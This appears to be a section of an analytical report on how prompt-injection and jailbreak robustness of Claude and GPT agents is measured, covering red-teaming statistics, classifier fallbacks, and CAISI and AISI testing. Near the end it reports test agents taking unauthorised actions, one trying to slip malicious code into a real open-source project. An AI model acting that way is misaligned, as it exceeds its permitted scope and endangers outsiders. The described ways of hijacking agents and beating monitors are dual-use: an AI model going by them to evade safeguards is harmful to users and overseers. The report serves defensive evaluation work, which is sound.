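| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 2.42% (20 of 40) | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 1.93% (5 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
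| Browser | 10 | 6.04% (18 of 110) | 0.09% (1 of 110) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The safeguards were probes alone for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser. The card has no browser results with only the probes on, so readers cannot tell how much of the browser improvement came from the action classifier.

Shade, an automated red-teaming tool made by Gray Swan, generated the coding and computer-use attacks. These tests were adaptive because Shade refines its attacks in response to what the model does. But for the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones. The training used the same 40 scenarios as the test, an advantage real attackers seldom have. Anthropic describes the threat model as deliberately permissive and expects repeated attempts to make a real attacker more likely to be caught.

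Professional red-teamers developed the browser attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on each model, so this is a static test of everything in the table. The zero for Fable 5.1 does not show what would happen if the red-teamers could adapt their attacks to auto mode. Even for attacks of this kind, zero in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

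### A safeguard that made another attack easier

The columns headed "without safeguards" include some responses from an older model, because Anthropic left on Fable's misuse classifiers, which send flagged requests to that model. For cybersecurity, the older model is Opus 4.8, which was much easier to deceive than Fable.

With the original coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of those attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests itself and resisted every attack. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests and must have failed on nearly 90% of them. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 and again resisted every attack.

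The browser results can be split in the same way. Of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded:

| Model that answered | Approximate attempts | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 121 | 20 | 17% |
| Opus 5 (the fallback for biology) | 55 | 1 | 2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 924 | 8 | 0.9% |

The weighted average for services with routers applies here too, because a safety classifier acts as the router. A defence meant to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks made it easier for outsiders to hijack honest users' agents. Neither testing Fable 5.1 alone nor testing whether the classifier catches harmful requests would have revealed the problem. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

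The comparison probably makes Fable 5.1 look somewhat more robust than it is, because the classifier did not divide the requests at random and may have left Fable 5.1 with attacks that were easier to resist. The fallback also does not always change the success rate much. On a fixed benchmark that Gray Swan built from its public competitions, attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time when a fallback model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did.

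### What the model and the probes contribute

In computer use, nearly all the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came without help from the probes. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, with or without the probes. With so few successes, the test can hardly measure what the probes add.

In coding, the probes prevented more than three-quarters of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1, whichever attacker Gray Swan used. They helped some models much more than others. Against the stronger attacker, they reduced the attack success rate from 91% to 18% for Opus 5 but only from 19% to 16% for the cheaper Sonnet 5 (both with reasoning switched on). Sonnet 5 was the most robust model without probes, but Fable 5.1 was the most robust with them. A developer who compared these two models only without probes would therefore choose the less robust one for a service that uses probes.

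The card does not explain the difference. The attacks that still worked on Sonnet 5 may have been ones the probes also tend to miss, in which case the probes would add little protection even if they catch many other attacks. The models may also respond differently to warnings. At least in the browser extension, a probe that detects an attack only triggers a warning to Claude to be suspicious of the content, and Claude still has to act on it.

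### From one attempt to 200

Gray Swan's fixed benchmark shows how risk grows over a small number of tries. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked on several models. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once, without probes:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
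| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

If attempts were independent, a 0.6% chance would grow to about 8.6% over 15 attempts. The measured 6.5% is a little lower, which suggests that some scenarios are harder than others. Fable 5.1's rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. The best model from another company reached 9.2% over all the scenarios, though Gray Swan may have tested some of the other companies' models with their own safeguards on.

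The independence formula does not hold over 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed in every coding scenario, but Fable 5.1 and its fallback model withstood all 200 attempts in nine of the 40 scenarios. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that in computer use, a single attack on it succeeded 17.8% of the time and that the rate had reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after about eight.

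Variation between scenarios also explains why probes help much less against an attacker who can keep trying the same task than against a stranger who sends one email. With the original coding attacker, probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by 78%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 31 to 18. With the stronger attacker, they cut successful attempts by 77%, and the number of scenarios fell from 38 to 36. For Opus 4.6 in computer use, the safeguards of the time lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

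### Why figures from different cards do not form a trend

According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the February 2026 coding test, even without safeguards. Seven months later, over half of the attempts succeeded against the newer Fable 5.1. Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, so the increase doesn't show that Claude had become easier to attack. Against the same model, Opus 5, on the same 40 scenarios, the stronger attacker raised the success rate from 2.7% to 91%.

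Comparing browser results across documents is just as misleading. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0% without safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of reading notes on an April 2026 system card, reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, had rates of 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them. The tests differed, and the newer figures appear to be shares of 148 scenarios, while the older one is a share of attempts.

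A benchmark can change while keeping its name. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a July result of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, Anthropic gave a figure of 4.8% for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. It had also dropped some older models from the comparison because recent competitions had targeted them, which made the attacks unfairly effective against them.

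Smaller changes can also matter. The September card was the first to include fallbacks in all these tests. It also corrected an error in earlier cards, where runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had allowed the models to reason. By then, Anthropic had also replaced the model that graded the November browser results with a method that produces fewer false positives. The safest comparisons are between models in the same card, because Anthropic usually reruns the older models under the new conditions.

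### Pasted text and an outside report

The tests in the September card do not cover every version of the deployed products. In August 2026, Four Signals' *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* drew attention to outside security research reporting a failure in Claude Code's auto mode.

Opus 5.5, released later in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported, but the company also disclosed a new weakness. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model became more robust to instructions in web pages and tool results but less robust to instructions in text that users paste in. When an honest user pastes in a supplier's email for a summary instead of letting Claude open the inbox, the supplier's words arrive inside the user's own message, so a model that ranks instructions by source may give them the user's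 authority.

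## Government testers inside ChatGPT Agent and Claude

Most published figures on Claude and GPT come from the companies that make them. Two government bodies have also tested these services: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The companies take part voluntarily. NIST announced the first American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It planned from the start to work with AISI on feedback to both companies.

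In September 2025 all four organisations published accounts of the work. The two companies' accounts contain nearly all the detail.

### Two software flaws and a hijacked agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It carries out tasks on a computer for its user, who may be logged in to several websites. CAISI got early access, which helped its team understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released product.

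OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

These were ordinary software flaws, and CAISI first thought they were useless to attackers because of the product's other security measures. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection, in an attack that bypassed the product's AI-based protections and succeeded about 50% of the time. OpenAI does not say whether the 50% is a share of attempts or of scenarios.

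Testing the software and the model separately would have missed the danger. A software audit would have found two flaws that nobody could exploit, and a test of the model would have found an agent that sometimes follows planted instructions, which was normal in 2025. CAISI's team had expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agent security, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, though that repair may have been harder. OpenAI does not say what it changed. The fix was probably in the software, since a company can repair a software flaw in a day but can hardly retrain a model that fast. If so, the agent remained about as easy to hijack as before, and a new software flaw could have made hijacking dangerous again.

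### Weaknesses in the biological safeguards

The other main project addressed a different threat, a user who wants help with a biological weapon. AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

Both AISI and CAISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found weaknesses both before and after release. The two companies' accounts cover these kinds of problem:

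| Layer | Kind of weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring models | Universal jailbreaks got past them | Further training, and repeated tests against those jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's product configuration | Harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation | Changes to the configuration |
| OpenAI's policy enforcement | Faults in how the service applied its rules | Repairs to the implementation |
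| Anthropic's early classifiers | Some inputs misled the classifier itself, and others hid their harmful content from it | Patches and better detection |
| Anthropic's safeguard architecture | One universal jailbreak exposed a whole class of weakness | A redesign |

The configuration problems show most clearly why someone has to test the whole service, because even a classifier with an excellent score gives no protection against content that never reaches it. OpenAI writes that end-to-end testing was especially useful for this reason.

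Anthropic's redesign follows Gao and colleagues' advice to fix bugs rather than attacks. The company does not describe the new architecture in its post. In 2026 it described an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. That classifier addresses a similar problem and may have come out of this work.

AISI judged that OpenAI's full system became substantially stronger over the project. Near the end, AISI's testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would therefore probably lose their account before finding one.

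Some invented numbers show why the flags matter. If each flag has an independent 1% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who triggers 500 of them keeps the account with a probability of

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%.

Account bans offer less protection if a banned person can return under another name, so they depend on how well the company checks its users' identities. The project did not test this part of the defence because OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers.

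### What the testers could see and switch off

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government testers much more access than an ordinary account provides. The testers received prototypes of safeguards before release, internal rules on what to block, and "helpful-only" models, which lack some or all of the usual protections. OpenAI also let AISI read the written reasoning of its monitoring models. Anthropic supplied live classifier scores and a list of weaknesses it already knew about.

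Testers can learn more when some safeguards are switched off. If the complete service blocks an attack, they can't tell which part stopped it. With the monitor off, they can see whether the model would have complied. They can then turn the monitor back on and check whether it catches that answer, which lets them measure how often the monitor misses attacks that succeed against the model. They can also compare answers with those of the unprotected model to judge how much detail a safeguard has removed.

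AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week. Anthropic had daily contact with the testers during critical phases. Repeated rounds allowed the testers to check the fixes, while a single test before release would have measured a version that the company was about to change.

No real attacker has this much help, and OpenAI says some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for an ordinary malicious user to discover. The results are therefore better evidence that a weakness exists than of how likely anyone is to exploit it. Anthropic recommends public bounty programmes as a complement, because they bring in many people with different ideas, while small expert teams find subtler problems.

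### The UK procedure for evaluating safeguards

AISI has also published a procedure that developers can follow themselves. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, has five steps:

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent such use. It should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions.
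2. **Plan the safeguards.** Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from getting access at all, and some keep the first two kinds working over time.
3. **Collect evidence.** This can include red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks, on single components or on everything together. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or review it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can make a safeguard inadequate after release.
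5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The developer writes down its justification, shows it to relevant outsiders, and ideally publishes a version without the sensitive parts.

The first step matters because a ban addressed to users doesn't specify what the service must do, whereas a test can show that the safeguards fail to meet a requirement set for them.

These steps don't specify how much evidence is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025), developed with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, offers one answer. It describes a hypothetical developer that uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The developer combines this with estimates of what the AI can do and who might misuse it to estimate the overall risk. After release, it keeps updating the risk estimate, for example with reports from a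 jailbreak bounty. If the risk becomes unacceptable, it strengthens the safeguards or changes how it offers the AI model.

This makes the decision easier to check, but the answer depends on how accurate the estimates are. AISI also says that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer in its example tests them separately and combines the results. Combining them requires an assumption about whether the same attacks beat several layers, as they often did in Microsoft's email contest. Separate tests can also miss flaws that matter only in combination, like those in ChatGPT Agent.

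### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

AISI often expresses the strength of a safeguard as the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says its testers had found one in every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. The time needed varied enormously:

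| Published | System | Kind of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed | Biological | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Unnamed, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| December 2025 | One unnamed model | Biological | About 5 hours |
| December 2025 | The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
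| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattacks | Often "within hours" |

The third and fourth rows come from a talk by Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, who leads AISI's red team.

Each figure seems to describe one search, so luck may have played a large part. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in every minute of work. If two systems are equally hard to beat, the chance that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is

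1 / (1 + r).

Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes, which gives a chance of about 2%, so the improvement between the first two systems is probably real, even on this crude model. The difference between six hours and seven is too small to show a real change.

In the first two rows, the expert's ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the later system required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. But AISI does not say whether the two systems came from the same company, so the gap may partly reflect how much different companies spend on defence.

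AISI thinks robustness depends more on spending than on model capability. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Systems released at about the same time differed greatly in how robust they were, and some could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

Protection also varies by subject, because companies have concentrated on biology and because requests with few harmless uses are easier to block. OpenAI's results fit this pattern. OpenAI reports that experts in its GPT-5.5 biology tests got past the model's own refusals, but that a classifier identified the important jailbreaks. On difficult test sets for GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk cases in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. This comparison is rough because the sets may differ in difficulty.

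### The tests of 2026

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the version it gave AISI for the final check had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the finished defence worked. OpenAI says the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks verified in a separate campaign by outside experts.

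For GPT-5.6, AISI again had access to the monitor's reasoning, the exact policies and live classifier labels. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing. Some let the model complete long agentic tasks, and they appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. This is serious because OpenAI's threat model assumes that an attacker would need dozens or hundreds of turns, and with a universal jailbreak the attacker doesn't have to find a new one for each turn.

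OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. After OpenAI's fixes, the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search no longer worked at all, but that result covers only one known attack, while AISI kept looking for new ones.

Expert hours may also become a less stable measure as experts' tools improve. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's testers using software that sends a model thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

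The published result for Claude Fable 5 in June was better. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026). Within days of the launch, a jailbreak led to the US export controls that took Fable 5 offline. This does not contradict the testers, since a jailbreak can cause trouble without being universal, but it shows that testers can find no universal jailbreak and still miss a weakness that a government considers serious.

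### Access, secrecy and expiry

Companies can withdraw from this kind of testing. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. AISI could still test the model later, but too late for Anthropic to fix problems before launch. Other companies have agreed to work more closely with AISI. In December 2025, AISI announced a wider partnership with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced one with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

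Giving testers a model with its safeguards off also creates a risk. Earlier in the summer, AISI had run cyber tests with internet access on and the companies' cyber safeguards disabled, to measure what the models could do. Ticong reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and that 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. OpenAI says its models were also involved in incidents during outside tests, under conditions unlike those of its normal services.

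Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards and tightened its controls. AISI also changed the security of its own test systems. These were tests of ability, but safeguard testers also need a separate barrier between the model and the outside world if they remove one protection to study another.

Outsiders have little to check the results against. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly refer readers to the companies' posts, though AISI confirms that it had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. No party has published the full list of weaknesses or said how many remain. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the companies chose what to describe. AISI's comparisons also omit the systems' names, so customers cannot use them to choose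 the safer product.

Even a complete account would soon be out of date. A new model, a retrained classifier or a changed setting can reopen or close an old weakness, as the faulty test version of GPT-5.5 illustrates. GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's most capable model about two months after AISI's findings on Sol appeared. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol and that OpenAI retests it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. It does not say how long an expert now needs to find a new jailbreak.
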